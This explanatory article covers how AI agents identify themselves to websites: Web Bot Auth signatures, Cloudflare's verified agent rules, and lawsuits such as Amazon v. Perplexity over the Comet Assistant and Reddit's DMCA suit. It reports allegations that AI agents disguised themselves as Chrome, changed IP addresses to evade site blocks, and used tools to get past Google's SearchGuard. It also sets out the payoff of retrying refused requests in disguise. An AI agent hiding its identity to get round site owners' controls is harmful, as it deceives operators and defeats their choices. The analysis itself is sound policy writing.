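In August 2025, Cloudflare had to infer who was behind the Chrome-like requests because nothing in them reliably identified the sender. An agent can now prove where a request comes from by signing it with a proposed standard called Web Bot Auth. Cloudflare has rewritten its rules to reward AI agents that identify themselves. But signing is voluntary, and some of Cloudflare's newer default settings give operators a reason to avoid it.

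### Why names and address lists fall short

A user-agent string doesn't prove an agent's identity, because anyone can copy it. *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (Meunier and Major, 2026), the current draft of Web Bot Auth, describes another problem with the string. A company may want its Chromium-based agent to identify itself as Chromium so that pages display properly, but may also want the site to know which company is visiting.

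A published list of IP addresses works well for identifying a company's agents if no one else uses those addresses. But many agents run on rented cloud servers, whose addresses the cloud company owns and publishes as its own. The agent's operator then publishes them again, and Meunier and Major note that little connects this second list to the company running the agent. The cloud company may later give the same address to another customer, whose software would then pass the check. With a cloud browser such as Browserbase, many customers can share an address at once, so the list could identify Browserbase but not the customer who requested the page.

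An operator can avoid this by buying its own block of addresses, but Meunier and Major say that is expensive and slow and requires specialists. The addresses may also have a bad reputation from a previous owner. Sharing a password with each website would work for an agent that visits a few partner sites, but not for one that might visit any site.

### How an agent signs a request

Web Bot Auth uses a pair of keys. The operator keeps the private key secret and uses it to make signatures. The public key can only check those signatures, not make them, so the operator can safely publish it.

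The operator publishes the public key in a directory, a small file on its own website, normally at a standard location. Each key can have a start and end date, and the sample key in the draft lasts 30 days. To change keys without interruption, the operator lists the old and new ones together for a while.

When the agent wants a page, it adds three headers to its request. This example adapts one from the draft to an imaginary assistant visiting an imaginary restaurant. The key name and signature are shortened placeholders, and the longest header runs over several lines:

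```
GET /menu HTTP/1.1
Host: restaurant.example
Signature-Agent: sig="https://assistant.example"
Signature-Input: sig=("signature-agent";key="sig" "@authority");
                 tag="web-bot-auth";
                 keyid="k7Qx2m";
                 created=1788253200;
                 expires=1788264000
Signature: sig=abc==
```

The Signature-Agent header gives the restaurant's site the location of the assistant's public keys. Signature-Input lists what the assistant signed, which here is the site's name ("@authority") and the Signature-Agent header. It also gives the signature's start and expiry times in seconds since the start of 1970, here three hours apart. The "keyid" identifies one key in the directory, and the last header contains the signature itself.

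The site, or a company such as Cloudflare acting for it, then makes the following checks:

1. It fetches the directory from the address in Signature-Agent, unless it already has a recent copy.
2. It finds the key that matches the "keyid".
3. It uses that key to test the signature against the parts of the request that the agent signed.
4. It confirms that the signature hasn't expired.

The test fails if someone has changed a signed part of the request or made the signature with a different key. If the site can't reach the directory, it should treat the request as unverified rather than invalid, because the operator's server may be down.

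The site must also record which directory each key came from. Otherwise an impostor could publish a key on its own website, wait for the site to store it, and then use the key to sign requests that name OpenAI's directory.

Someone who copies the signature can't use it at another site, because it covers the restaurant site's name. They could use it to request other pages from the restaurant's site until it expires, unless the agent has also signed the page's path. Meunier and Major recommend an expiry of no more than 24 hours. If someone steals the private key, the operator can only remove the matching public key from the directory and wait for sites to refresh their copies.

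### What a valid signature establishes

A valid signature shows that the sender holds the private key matching a public key in the named directory. If the site knows that the directory belongs to Perplexity, it can be confident that the request came from Perplexity or from someone using Perplexity's key.

The site learns much less if it doesn't know the directory's owner. Anyone can register a domain and start signing requests from it, and an operator whose agent has a bad reputation can abandon one domain and set up another. Meunier and Major don't try to prevent this. They write that their protocol "targets honest clients that want to be recognised across requests".

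Browserbase's Web Bot Auth signature shows only that a request came through Browserbase, so it isn't evidence of good conduct. Browserbase can vet its customers and refuse the bad ones, but it claims too much when it says that Web Bot Auth will let it "assert the good intentions" of their agents.

A signature does not reveal which user asked for the page. Meunier and Major advise operators to use keys that represent a company or a service, because a key tied to one person would let sites track that person across the web.

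They do show how a site could learn which company had rented a browser. The company's agent signs the request, then the browser provider adds its own signature, which also covers the agent's, so the site can check both. If Browserbase had been signing all its traffic in August 2025, Cloudflare could have looked for its signature on the disputed 3–6 million daily requests. A second signature from Perplexity would have shown which of them were Perplexity's, although a customer that wanted to hide could still have left its own signature off.

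Signing also lets an agent keep a browser's user-agent string while identifying its operator in the signature, which weakens the most innocent reason for posing as Chrome. The agent would still look like Chromium to sites that don't check signatures.

Web Bot Auth could not have exposed the Chrome-like requests in Cloudflare's test, because nobody had to sign them. Meunier and Major stress that a missing signature doesn't show whether the visitor is a person or a bot, or whether it is trying to hide.

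### Where the standard stands

Web Bot Auth is not yet a finished standard. In December 2025, the working group's page at the Internet Engineering Task Force, *Web Bot Auth (webbotauth)*, listed drafts from individual contributors but none that the group had adopted. On 1 September 2026, the group adopted the draft by Meunier, of Cloudflare, and Major, of Google. They intend it to become a formal internet standard, but it will lapse on 5 March 2027 unless a newer version replaces it. The draft builds on a general method for signing web requests, which was published as a specification in February 2024.

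Companies are already adopting Web Bot Auth, though the group has not finished its work. Cloudflare announced its support in May 2025, three months before it accused Perplexity. Visa and Mastercard use Web Bot Auth in their schemes for approving AI shopping agents, according to Cloudflare's *Securing agentic commerce*.

Older methods remain in use, even at companies that sign some requests. AI Agent Index's *ChatGPT*, an entry in an MIT-hosted catalogue of AI agents, lists user-agent strings and IP ranges, but not signatures, as the ways ChatGPT identifies itself to websites. OpenAI's separate ChatGPT agent, which operates a browser for the user, was among the first agents that Cloudflare recognised by signature.

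### Verified bots and signed agents

When the dispute began, being a verified bot mostly meant getting through Cloudflare's defences. Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare Delists And Blocks Perplexity From Crawling Websites* describes the verified bot list as a whitelist for sites that Cloudflare protects. To stay on it, a bot had to follow policies such as obeying robots.txt.

Cloudflare removed Perplexity's verified-bot status in August 2025. Cloudflare's standard bot-blocking tools let verified bots through, so losing that status meant the tools could block Perplexity's declared agents as well. The removal did not affect sites outside Cloudflare's network, and a Cloudflare customer that wanted Perplexity's visits could presumably still allow them.

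Corral and colleagues wrote that they had removed Perplexity from the list because its behaviour was incompatible with transparency and with following websites' preferences. Perplexity's declared agents therefore lost their status partly because of requests that didn't carry their names. This is reasonable, since undeclared agents were never on the list and Cloudflare can only remove the operator's declared ones.

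Later that month, Cloudflare created a second category called signed agents. According to Lee's *The age of agents*, a signed agent must generally take its directions from users rather than one company, sign its requests with Web Bot Auth, and comply with Cloudflare's policy. The first signed agents were ChatGPT agent, Browserbase, Anchor Browser (another cloud browser company) and Goose, an open-source agent from the payments company Block. Browserbase joined within four weeks of Perplexity blaming Browserbase's traffic for Cloudflare's figures.

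Lee illustrates the difference between signed agents and verified bots with two Cloudflare products. Browser Rendering, a cloud browser that customers control, was a signed agent. URL Scanner visits pages through Browser Rendering, but it was a verified bot because Cloudflare directs its visits and gives it its own signature. A company can therefore rent a shared browser and still identify itself. Perplexity could presumably do the same when it uses Browserbase, if Browserbase supports it.

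On 1 July 2026, Cloudflare merged the two categories. According to Cloudflare's *Verified bots*, every agent on the combined list must identify itself honestly and not abuse its access. An agent can prove its identity with a signature, a published IP list and a stable user-agent string, or reverse DNS, which looks up the domain name attached to an IP address. Cloudflare labels an agent "Intermediary" if it takes instructions from many different users, as Browserbase does, and "Direct" otherwise.

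The "Intermediary" label is a warning to sites that trusting the operator doesn't mean trusting everyone who uses its service. Lee and Becker propose in *Your site, your rules* that intermediaries name the party behind each request (OpenAI, in their example) in an existing header called Forwarded. If Browserbase used the header this way, a site could refuse Perplexity without refusing Browserbase's other customers. The site would have to rely on Browserbase to identify its customers truthfully. Cloudflare describes the idea as an experiment.

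The merger also ended default access for verified bots. A site's settings for the bot's type of activity, such as search or training, now determine whether it gets in. Cloudflare still blocks unverified bots by default.

### Verified agents and robots.txt

Cloudflare currently requires verified bots to obey robots.txt. It gives "user-driven agents" as an example of verified bots, but most large operators of such agents say that robots.txt might not apply to these agents. If Cloudflare applied the rule strictly, it would have to exclude any agent that ignores the file when a user asks for a page.

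Cloudflare may judge an agent by what it does, regardless of its operator's stated policy. This would help an operator that reserves the right to ignore robots.txt but seldom does so. It would not help ChatGPT-User much. Chen, Canini and colleagues found in autumn 2026 that this agent never requested the file.

Cloudflare may instead apply the robots.txt condition mainly to crawlers. Its examples of a breach include an "AI Crawler" that ignores a robots.txt instruction to wait between requests, but none involves a fetch made for a user. Lee and Becker also omit robots.txt when they summarise the conditions, asking only that operators represent themselves honestly and don't abuse the access they get. This reading fits the merged category best, although the written rule makes no exception for fetches made for users.

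The ambiguity matters less on Cloudflare's network than elsewhere, because customers there can block user-directed agents. But it is still unfair to companies that follow robots.txt. If agents that ignore robots.txt can have the same status as Anthropic's, Anthropic gets no benefit from Cloudflare for obeying it. Cloudflare should either enforce the condition or say which agents it applies to.

### Whether Perplexity-User has regained its status

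There is no good public evidence that Cloudflare has verified Perplexity-User again. Neither company appears to have announced it.

Cloudflare's *Verified bots* page names Perplexity-User as an example of an "AI Assistant", but only in a list of older categories that Cloudflare keeps so that customers' existing rules still work. The list also includes "Google Bard", a name Google dropped in early 2024, so it doesn't reliably show which bots are verified now.

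Cloudflare's public bot directory also lists Perplexity-User. In June 2026, the entry categorized the agent as "AI Assistant" and included no statement about verification. Being listed doesn't show that a bot is verified, because the directory includes every bot Cloudflare tracks, according to the company's *Changelog*. The entry does include an address for a Web Bot Auth key directory, so Perplexity may have started signing its requests or prepared to, but signing meets only the first of Cloudflare's two conditions.

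Perplexity's agent might have trouble qualifying as a verified bot, because it generally ignores robots.txt and Cloudflare requires that a verified bot has not been seen evading site owners' preferences. Lee and Becker add that a bot can't be verified if it reproduces content in full. They describe the "full" level of use as "summarize and reproduce", which could cover Perplexity's answers, depending on how Cloudflare classifies them.

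### The incentive to hide

Agents that identify themselves accurately are easier to block. Under the default settings that Lee and Becker announced for new domains from 15 September 2026, Cloudflare blocks user-directed agents and training crawlers on pages that display advertisements, but allows search crawlers. Lee and Becker reason that an advertisement shows the owner wanted a person to see the page. The new defaults do not apply automatically to existing customers' sites, and any owner can choose different settings.

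Together with the existing block on unverified bots, the new default works out roughly like this:

| Visitor to a new domain | Can it read pages with ads? | Can it read other pages? |
|---|---|---|
| Verified agent fetching for a user | No | Yes |
| Declared agent without verified status | No | No |
| Undeclared agent that Cloudflare detects | No | No |
| Undeclared agent that Cloudflare misses | Yes | Yes |

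An operator that always hides its identity gives up reliable access to the pages in the last column. It can keep that access, and also get some of the forbidden pages, by using its real name first and a browser's name only after a refusal. Cloudflare accused Perplexity of this second approach.

The main deterrent to crawling in disguise is the risk of losing verified status. Suppose an assistant tries to fetch 100 pages from sites on Cloudflare's network, and the sites refuse 30 because it is an AI agent. If it accepts the refusals, it gets 70 pages. If it retries the 30 in disguise and half of those requests succeed, it gets 85. If Cloudflare catches it and the sites then block it completely, it gets none. With these invented figures, disguise yields more pages on average as long as the chance of getting caught is below about 18%.

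Losing Cloudflare's verification is a serious penalty because it removes a company's trusted status across more than 20% of web domains. Lee and Becker call this loss "a deterrent with teeth". The penalty is weaker if many site owners make exceptions for a popular assistant, and it has little effect on a company that has already lost its status. Perplexity could still benefit from regaining verification, but until then it has less to lose than a verified company.

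Lee and Becker recognise that incentives can push companies towards evasion. They argue that sites hesitate to block established search companies that use one bot for both search and training, because they could lose search visitors. A newer company lacks that protection and may hide its bot's identity to get similar access.

How much an agent gains by identifying itself also depends on its purpose. A shopping agent has good reason to do so if a merchant or payment network will only deal with agents it knows. An agent that summarizes news articles gains less, since the page contains the same text whatever name the agent gives. Many of the pages it reads also carry advertisements.

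In November 2026, Cloudflare's *See the agents, set the terms* (2026) announced controls for "personal agents", AI agents that browse on someone's behalf. Site owners can now set individual rules for the most-used ones, so a shop could admit one company's agent and refuse another's. Because sites no longer have to treat all agents alike, those they like have more reason to identify themselves, while those they dislike have more reason to hide.

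Cloudflare also added a way to act against one person's account without blocking everyone who uses the same assistant. It covers only logins and sign-ups, so it wouldn't help a publisher whose articles Perplexity reads without an account. Cloudflare says that requests from assistants it doesn't recognise "appear as ordinary traffic", which would suit an operator that wants to avoid these controls.

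Blocking every agent may become impractical. *Agents aren’t humans (but they kinda are)* (2026), a Cloudflare position paper published the day after the new controls, describes agents as intermediaries that hide users from websites. As Rijo (2026) summarises the argument in *Websites pay for nearly all 14 AI agent problems, Cloudflare argues*, a site could once block such services and ask people to switch them off, but that no longer works if most traffic comes through them. Cloudflare's paper gives no figure for current agent traffic and no date for when it might overtake human browsing.

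### Cloudflare as gatekeeper

Some critics support signatures but object to Cloudflare deciding whose signatures count. Agent Community's *Web Bot Auth, not for agents* calls the method "the right primitive", meaning the right basic tool, but criticises the requirement that agents apply to Cloudflare, meet its policy and send enough traffic before they get a widely trusted status. Agents can also drop off Cloudflare's list when their traffic goes quiet. New and specialised agents therefore start at a disadvantage, and Cloudflare strengthens its own business by controlling the list.

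Galilee, Papper and Galloni give Cloudflare's side in *Building an open Agentic Internet*. They say the company builds on open standards that anyone can implement, that "Cloudflare is one option, not the whole stack," and that it gives its own products no privileged access.

That answer is fair for the signatures, because any website can fetch an operator's keys and check a request without asking Cloudflare, and the operator doesn't need to register with anyone first. Cloudflare also declined in 2025 to class its own Browser Rendering as a verified bot.

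A site that verifies a signature from an unknown company still has to decide whether to trust that company. Meunier and Major deliberately leave that decision out of their protocol, and most small sites will probably let Cloudflare make it for them. Cloudflare also sells cloud browsers that compete with others on its list of trusted agents. Open standards don't remove that conflict of interest. Publishing the reasons for each removal from the list and allowing independent appeals would help more.

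Rijo reports that Cloudflare has announced a coalition on agents that act for users, which is meant to take proposals to standards bodies. The coalition could spread some of this power, but Cloudflare has not named the members.

### Privacy and small developers

Identifying the company behind an agent reveals little about the agent's users. The risk is that sites will then ask for more information, since a shop that receives a fraudulent order wants to know which customer was responsible. Lee and Becker admit that their system of trust might not extend beyond "the users who can afford to be identifiable".

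One proposal is the Private Access Control Token (PACT), which Cloudflare announced with Mozilla, Google, Microsoft and Shopify. A site that already knows someone, perhaps from past purchases, can vouch for them by issuing an anonymous token, which their agent can then present at another site. Galilee and colleagues say this should let legitimate agents in more easily.

The token would help people who already have a history with a participating site more than people who avoid accounts. A publisher would learn from it that a trustworthy person was behind a request, but not which company had sent the request, which was the issue in the Perplexity dispute. A publisher that had refused Perplexity would still need a signature or some other declaration to recognize its requests.

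Signing requests is fairly cheap for small developers, who don't have to buy a block of addresses and can use free signing code in several programming languages. Applying to Cloudflare and reaching its traffic threshold could be harder. The November controls also cover only the most popular agents individually, so the general setting will probably determine whether a small agent is allowed or blocked.

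Signing requests is harder for open-source agents that run on people's own computers. If the developer put one private key in every copy, anyone could extract it and impersonate the agent. If each user had a separate key, sites could use it to recognise that user. The developer could sign requests on a central server instead, but would then have to run a service and handle everyone's traffic. Meunier and Major warn against both shared keys and keys tied to individuals, so their draft offers such projects no easy solution.

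### Agents that never sign

These difficulties make it hard to justify requiring a signature from every automated visitor. Meunier and Major write that their protocol gives sites no grounds to treat unsigned requests differently, and they leave the choice to each site. A general ban on unsigned automated visitors would also be hard to enforce. In *Know Your Agent*, a briefing for managers of public services and businesses, Loosemore (2026) warns that an agent working inside someone's own browser may look exactly like that person.

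Loosemore recommends checking signatures where they exist and limiting what any visitor can do. A service might cap spending, ask the person to confirm an unusual action, or provide a way to undo it. Search Engine Journal similarly concludes that rules for agents that won't identify themselves must be based on the agents' behavior.

This advice suits banks and shops better than publishers. A bank can hold a suspicious payment until the customer confirms it, but a publisher can't take back an article after the server has sent it. Publishers can limit how many pages one visitor reads, but an assistant may need only one article to answer a question.

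## Court rulings on AI agents that do not identify themselves

No court appears to have tested Cloudflare's findings. The closest rulings come from two cases about other conduct by Perplexity. Amazon objects to Perplexity's AI assistant, which shops from a browser on the customer's own computer, and Reddit alleges that Perplexity obtained Reddit posts through a company that collects them from Google's search results. Neither ruling depended on Cloudflare's post, and it isn't clear how far publishers' complaints against Perplexity rely on it.

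Both rulings also came early in their cases. The judges considered whether claims were likely to succeed or could go ahead, and no court has yet decided in either case whether Perplexity broke the law.

### Amazon and the Comet browser

Perplexity's Comet browser includes an optional AI feature, the Assistant, which can carry out tasks on websites, such as finding a product on Amazon and buying it through the user's account.

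Before Comet came out, Amazon told Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the Amazon store, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray. Amazon then wanted a user-agent string that would show when a user had activated the Assistant, which would have let Amazon recognise and block it. Perplexity declined to send one.

Amazon identified and blocked the Assistant anyway, at least at first. *Agentic AI Deserves a Presumption of Authorization* (Wu, 2026) quotes a court filing in which Amazon describes building a "digital fingerprint" of the agent from network traffic and browser data. Amazon alleges that Perplexity disguised the software to get around the blocks.

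Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025. In its complaint, Amazon alleges that Perplexity's agent "covertly poses as a human customer" using Google Chrome, according to JD Supra's *Amazon Claims It's a Victim of AI Lockpicking*. Amazon's conditions of use require AI agents to identify themselves and not conceal what they are doing. But Amazon based its case on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), the federal law against hacking, and on a similar California law.

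### The injunction of March 2026

To win a civil claim under the CFAA, Amazon had to show that Perplexity:

1. intentionally accessed a computer,
2. had no authorisation to do so, or went beyond it,
3. obtained information as a result,
4. took that information from a "protected computer", a term that covers practically any machine on the internet, and
5. caused at least $5,000 of loss within a year.

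On 9 March 2026, Judge Maxine Chesney of the federal district court in San Francisco found that Amazon would probably succeed. She barred Perplexity's agents from the protected areas of Amazon's store and ordered Perplexity to destroy the data Comet had obtained there.

Chesney based her decision on the second requirement. She followed Facebook v. Power Ventures, a 2016 ruling about a service that logged in to Facebook with its users' permission and gathered their social media in one place. The service continued after Facebook told it to stop. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western United States, held that the service needed permission from Facebook as well as from the users. No court had applied that rule to AI agents before, according to Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026). Chesney found that Perplexity had the users' permission but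 not Amazon's.

The injunction never took effect. The Ninth Circuit put it on hold later in March while considering Perplexity's appeal, as Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026) reported.

### Why the appeals court disagreed

On 4 August 2026, a three-judge Ninth Circuit panel threw out the injunction. Judge Milan Smith's opinion addresses only the first requirement, access.

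The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a protected computer, and the judges read "whoever" to mean a person. They described the Assistant, however advanced, as "a tool, not a person for statutory purposes". Following Van Buren v. United States, a 2021 Supreme Court decision, they took access to mean entering a computer system or a part of one. They concluded that the user had entered Amazon's computers, with the Assistant's help.

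The user's Comet browser requests a page from Amazon and displays it. Comet's Assistant takes screenshots of what the browser shows and sends them to Perplexity's servers, which send back instructions on what to do next. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's.

According to Rijo (2026), in *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent*, the judges found the clearest account of how Perplexity's Comet works in a brief from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, and three other organisations joined the brief. *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026) divides Comet into an ordinary browser, the Assistant inside it, and the AI systems on Perplexity's servers, and points out that only the browser communicates with a website. The user's Amazon password stays on their device.

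Perplexity won because of the route the requests took. The distinction between tools and persons matters less than it seems to, because nobody had accused the Assistant itself of hacking, and "whoever" includes companies such as Perplexity.

The judges distinguished Power Ventures on the same ground. In that case the company's own systems had caused messages to be sent on Facebook, and the court had assumed without discussion that this was access. The judges also considered a case about BrandTotal, in which a lower court had found that a browser extension did not access Facebook by collecting data that Facebook had already sent to the user's computer. The Assistant does more than that extension, since it clicks and types, but neither company's servers contacted the website directly.

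They also worried that if Perplexity was hacking Amazon, a user who told the Assistant to buy something might be guilty of helping. The CFAA carries criminal penalties, and courts are supposed to read ambiguous criminal laws in the defendant's favour.

The judges' reasoning is less thorough on the Californian law, which defines access more broadly, to include instructing a computer or causing input to it. Perplexity's servers do determine what the Assistant clicks, but the judges said the law applies only to the person who accesses the computer or causes the access, and that this person was the user.

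They also thought Amazon had shown little harm. According to Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA*, they found Amazon's security concerns unconvincing and its worry that the Assistant might not choose the best price or product to be weak and abstract.

### What the ruling left open

The judges wrote, "We do not establish a new legal regime governing agentic AI" (quoted in McCarthy, 2026, *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*). They ruled only on access under the hacking laws, based on the evidence so far. They did not decide whether Perplexity might be liable in tort (civil wrongs such as trespass), or whether other evidence might show that it controls the Assistant closely enough to have entered Amazon's servers itself.

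The judges did not decide whether the Assistant has to identify itself. The opinion puts Perplexity's refusal to send an identifying user-agent string "at the core of the dispute", but the judges found that Perplexity did not access Amazon's computers, so they did not need to rule on whether the refusal was acceptable. The ruling therefore does not establish that an agent may be disguised.

According to a footnote, Amazon can still regulate its users through its terms of service, for example by closing the accounts of customers who use the Assistant, though Wu found nothing in the record to suggest that it has. Ropes & Gray lists breach of contract, trespass and unfair competition as other claims that website owners might bring against an AI company.

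On 18 August, Amazon asked for a rehearing before eleven of the court's judges. MediaPost's *Amazon Presses Perplexity Shopping Agent Ban* quotes its argument that a user may simply say "order paper towels", after which Perplexity's systems direct the Assistant to the Amazon store, log in with the user's stored details and click through the pages. On that account, the user never chose Amazon. A software industry association supported the petition, arguing that the ruling left "profound uncertainty" about when a company is responsible for what its agent does, according to MLex's *Software group backs rehearing in Amazon case against Perplexity AI* (2026).

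The paper towels example supports Amazon's argument, because it's hard to say that someone entered a shop they never mentioned. But it doesn't cover users who ask for something on Amazon by name, and the injunction would have blocked those requests too. The court rejected the petition on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). The case has gone back to Chesney's court, which does not appear to have issued a major ruling since.

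### Requests from a company's own servers

The requests that Cloudflare complained about took a different route. When Perplexity-User fetches a page to answer a question, a server sends the request, and the user's computer never contacts the website.

| How the page is fetched | Machine that contacts the website | Position under the August ruling |
|---|---|---|
| Comet's Assistant | The user's computer | The user accesses the site |
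| Perplexity-User | Perplexity's server | Not decided |
| Rented cloud browser | The supplier's server | Not decided |

On a plain reading, the ruling gives Perplexity little protection for the second and third routes. The judges stressed that Perplexity "does not directly communicate with Amazon's servers", but Perplexity-User does communicate directly with publishers' servers. Cooley and Ropes & Gray both warn AI companies that direct contact might change the result. Amazon's argument about paper towels is also stronger here, since someone who asks whether a restaurant is good has usually not chosen which websites to consult. The argument would not apply to the people who asked Perplexity about Cloudflare's test domains, because they had named the sites.

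Wu thinks the location of the machine running an agent is a poor test, because AI agents increasingly run on their makers' servers and the same task shouldn't become hacking when the software moves. Wu proposes asking whom the agent was acting for. A company whose agent does what the user asked would normally share the user's right of access, but would lose it by using the visit for its own purposes. A fetch by Perplexity-User to answer one question would probably pass this test, but one that also added to Perplexity's index might not.

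Copyright law offers some support for treating the user as the one who acts. Eric Goldman, a law professor who added comments to McCarthy's article, cites the Cablevision case, in which a company recorded television programmes for its customers on its own equipment. The court held that the customers made the copies because they pressed the button. Asking Perplexity a question is a little like pressing that button, except that Perplexity's users often haven't chosen the page, as Cablevision's customers had chosen the programme.

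Goldman also recalls a contrary case. RMG supplied software that ticket brokers used to buy tickets from Ticketmaster, and relayed their requests through many IP addresses so that Ticketmaster would block fewer of them. Ticketmaster won against RMG on several legal theories even though, as Goldman understands the facts, the brokers operated the software. If a court accepted Cloudflare's account that Perplexity changed IP addresses, it might find the dispute more similar to the RMG case than to Cablevision.

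The location test seems especially odd when applied to a cloud browser. If the machine's owner is the one accessing the site, then Browserbase accessed any page it fetched for Perplexity, and Perplexity could avoid the hacking law by renting browsers. A court would more likely ask who gave the instruction, and conclude that Perplexity accessed the site, or that the user did if the court agreed with Wu.

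Perplexity might not need to win this argument. Even if it did access a publisher's server, the CFAA requires that the access was without authorisation, and the Ninth Circuit has held that this concept doesn't apply to public web pages. In hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn (2022), hiQ kept collecting public LinkedIn profiles after LinkedIn told it to stop. The court compared a password requirement to a gate and reasoned that a computer hosting public pages has "erected no gates to lift or lower in the first place". EFF wanted the court to decide the Amazon case the same way, because anyone can see most of Amazon's pages without logging in.

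The firewall on Cloudflare's test sites blocked Perplexity's declared agents but did not require a password. After hiQ, such a firewall is probably not enough in the Ninth Circuit to make access "without authorization" under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. LinkedIn, the site scraped in that case, also had technical defences, which blocked around 95 million automated attempts a day. The Supreme Court left open in Van Buren whether only technical limits count, and courts elsewhere in the United States need not follow hiQ.

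EFF argues more broadly that a stricter reading would harm people who have nothing to do with AI companies. ProPublica reporters used software that imitated an ordinary Amazon customer to find out how Amazon ranked its prices. Researchers studying racial discrimination on Airbnb used automated browsers to send inquiries to hosts. Both projects would have been much harder if the software had been required to identify itself, and a hacking law that punished concealment would cover them along with Perplexity. This is a strong reason to keep criminal law out of the dispute, but a weaker reason for a company answering millions of questions a day to hide its name, because that company is not investigating the sites it visits.

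### Reddit's planted post

On 22 October 2025, Reddit sued Perplexity and three data companies: Oxylabs, AWMProxy, and SerpApi, which sells access to Google's search results. Reddit's *Complaint* (2025) accuses them of "industrial-scale, unlawful circumvention" of data protections.

As part of its evidence, Reddit says that it published a test post that only Google's crawler could reach, and that Perplexity reproduced its contents within hours. If so, the text almost certainly passed through Google's search results. Reddit, unlike Cloudflare, wanted to show that Perplexity could get a site's text without visiting the site. The test can't establish which company took the text from Google.

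Reddit relies on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act (DMCA), which forbids getting around a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a copyrighted work. The measure here is SearchGuard, which Google uses to keep software from collecting its search results. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Reddit v. SerpApi LLC* (2026), Reddit alleges that Perplexity used SerpApi's tool to get past SearchGuard, took extracts of Reddit posts from the results, and put them in a database it uses to produce answers.

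Perplexity responded to Reddit's scraping claims in January 2026 by arguing that it couldn't be liable for merely buying scraped data. Bloomberg Law's *Perplexity Blasts Reddit's 'Daisy Chain' Site-Scraping Claims* (2026) reports Perplexity's objection that a "remarkable" number of steps separated it from any wrongdoing.

On 31 July 2026, Judge Paul Engelmayer in New York let most of Reddit's DMCA claims proceed. He accepted that SearchGuard counts as an access control under the DMCA. He dismissed Reddit's state-law claims and one DMCA claim about selling technology that defeats copy protection. Shopifreaks' *Reddit's DMCA case against SerpApi and Perplexity survives dismissal* (2026) reports that he found it plausible that SerpApi sold a tool for defeating Google's controls and that Perplexity paid to use it.

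That last finding is relevant to Perplexity's habit of pointing to suppliers, as it did in 2024 and again when it blamed Browserbase. Perplexity remained a defendant in the Reddit case after the first stage, even though a supplier was involved. But the judge had to assume at that stage that Reddit's allegations were true, and Perplexity can still argue at trial that it bought data and did not break through any barriers.

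Reddit could also lose on other grounds. Less than two weeks earlier, another judge had dismissed a nearly identical suit by Google against SerpApi, partly because Google didn't own much of the material in its results. Reddit has a similar difficulty because its users generally keep the copyright in their posts, as Search Engine World's *Reddit's DMCA Case Against Scrapers Survives, Despite Google's Earlier Loss* points out. Engelmayer distinguished the cases because Reddit's licence agreement with Google specified prohibited uses, while Google had relied on its licences only in general terms. No finding of liability appears to have been made since.

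### Whether robots.txt is a barrier in law

A federal court in New York has rejected the idea that robots.txt is an access control, even if SearchGuard can count as one. The publisher Ziff Davis had argued that OpenAI got around a technical measure when its crawler ignored the file. Judge Sidney Stein dismissed the claim on 15 December 2025, in *In re OpenAI, Inc. Copyright Infringement Litigation*. *Ziff Davis v OpenAI key copyright litigation ruling* (Sookman, 2025) describes this as the first such ruling in a copyright case about AI.

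Under the DMCA, a measure effectively controls access if a visitor normally has to apply some information, process or treatment, with the copyright owner's authority, to reach the work. A password meets that definition, but a crawler can get a page without ever opening robots.txt. Stein compared the file to a sign asking visitors to keep off the grass.

In Healthcare Advocates v. Harding, from 2007, a Pennsylvania court went the other way and treated robots.txt as an access control for old pages stored in the Internet Archive. The facts were unusual because the Archive had set up its own system to enforce the file, which an ordinary website does not have. Stein's view also fits the robots.txt standard, which says that its rules do not authorise access.

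A network block falls somewhere between a robots.txt file and SearchGuard. A firewall refuses visitors, but if it only checks the names they give, it's doubtful that giving a false one circumvents a "process" in the DMCA's sense. A challenge that every visitor must pass seems to fit the statutory definition better. Cloudflare said none of the disputed traffic could pass its managed challenge, so that traffic should not have reached pages protected by it.

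Despite the DMCA ruling, robots.txt could still help a publisher show that a company knew its crawler was unwelcome, which might matter in a contract or trespass claim.

### What is lawful and what is fair

These rulings give website owners little help against an agent that hides its identity on public pages. Liability under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act depends on who accessed a computer and whether access was restricted, and the DMCA applies when a technical measure controlled access to a copyrighted work. Neither law generally requires software to identify who sent it.

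Other laws may punish deception. After hiQ beat LinkedIn on the hacking claim, a lower court found that hiQ had broken LinkedIn's user agreement by scraping and by using fake profiles. The case ended with $500,000 in damages and a permanent injunction against hiQ, according to Ropes & Gray. A news site would have more difficulty winning such a contract claim, because a visitor to a public page may never have agreed to any terms. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Agentic Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also reports that Senator Mark Warner has introduced a bill to set federal rules for consumer AI agents.

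A site's reasonable expectations don't depend on whether it could win a lawsuit. A publisher that has refused Perplexity by name can reasonably expect it not to return identifying itself as Chrome, even if doing so is legal.

Amazon's complaint is harder to judge. Comet's user is at their own computer, has a valid account and wants to buy something, and Comet's Chrome-like user-agent string is close to the truth. Amazon also competes with Perplexity. According to Wu, its "Buy for Me" service sends agents to make purchases on other retailers' sites, even as Amazon tries to keep Perplexity's agent off its own. Amazon still has a reasonable interest in knowing whether a person or a program is placing an order, since it has to deal with any mistakes, and a signed request could provide that information. Identifying the Assistant was difficult for Perplexity because Amazon had said it would use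 the information to block it. But Perplexity could have done so and challenged the block openly, arguing that customers are entitled to choose their own software.
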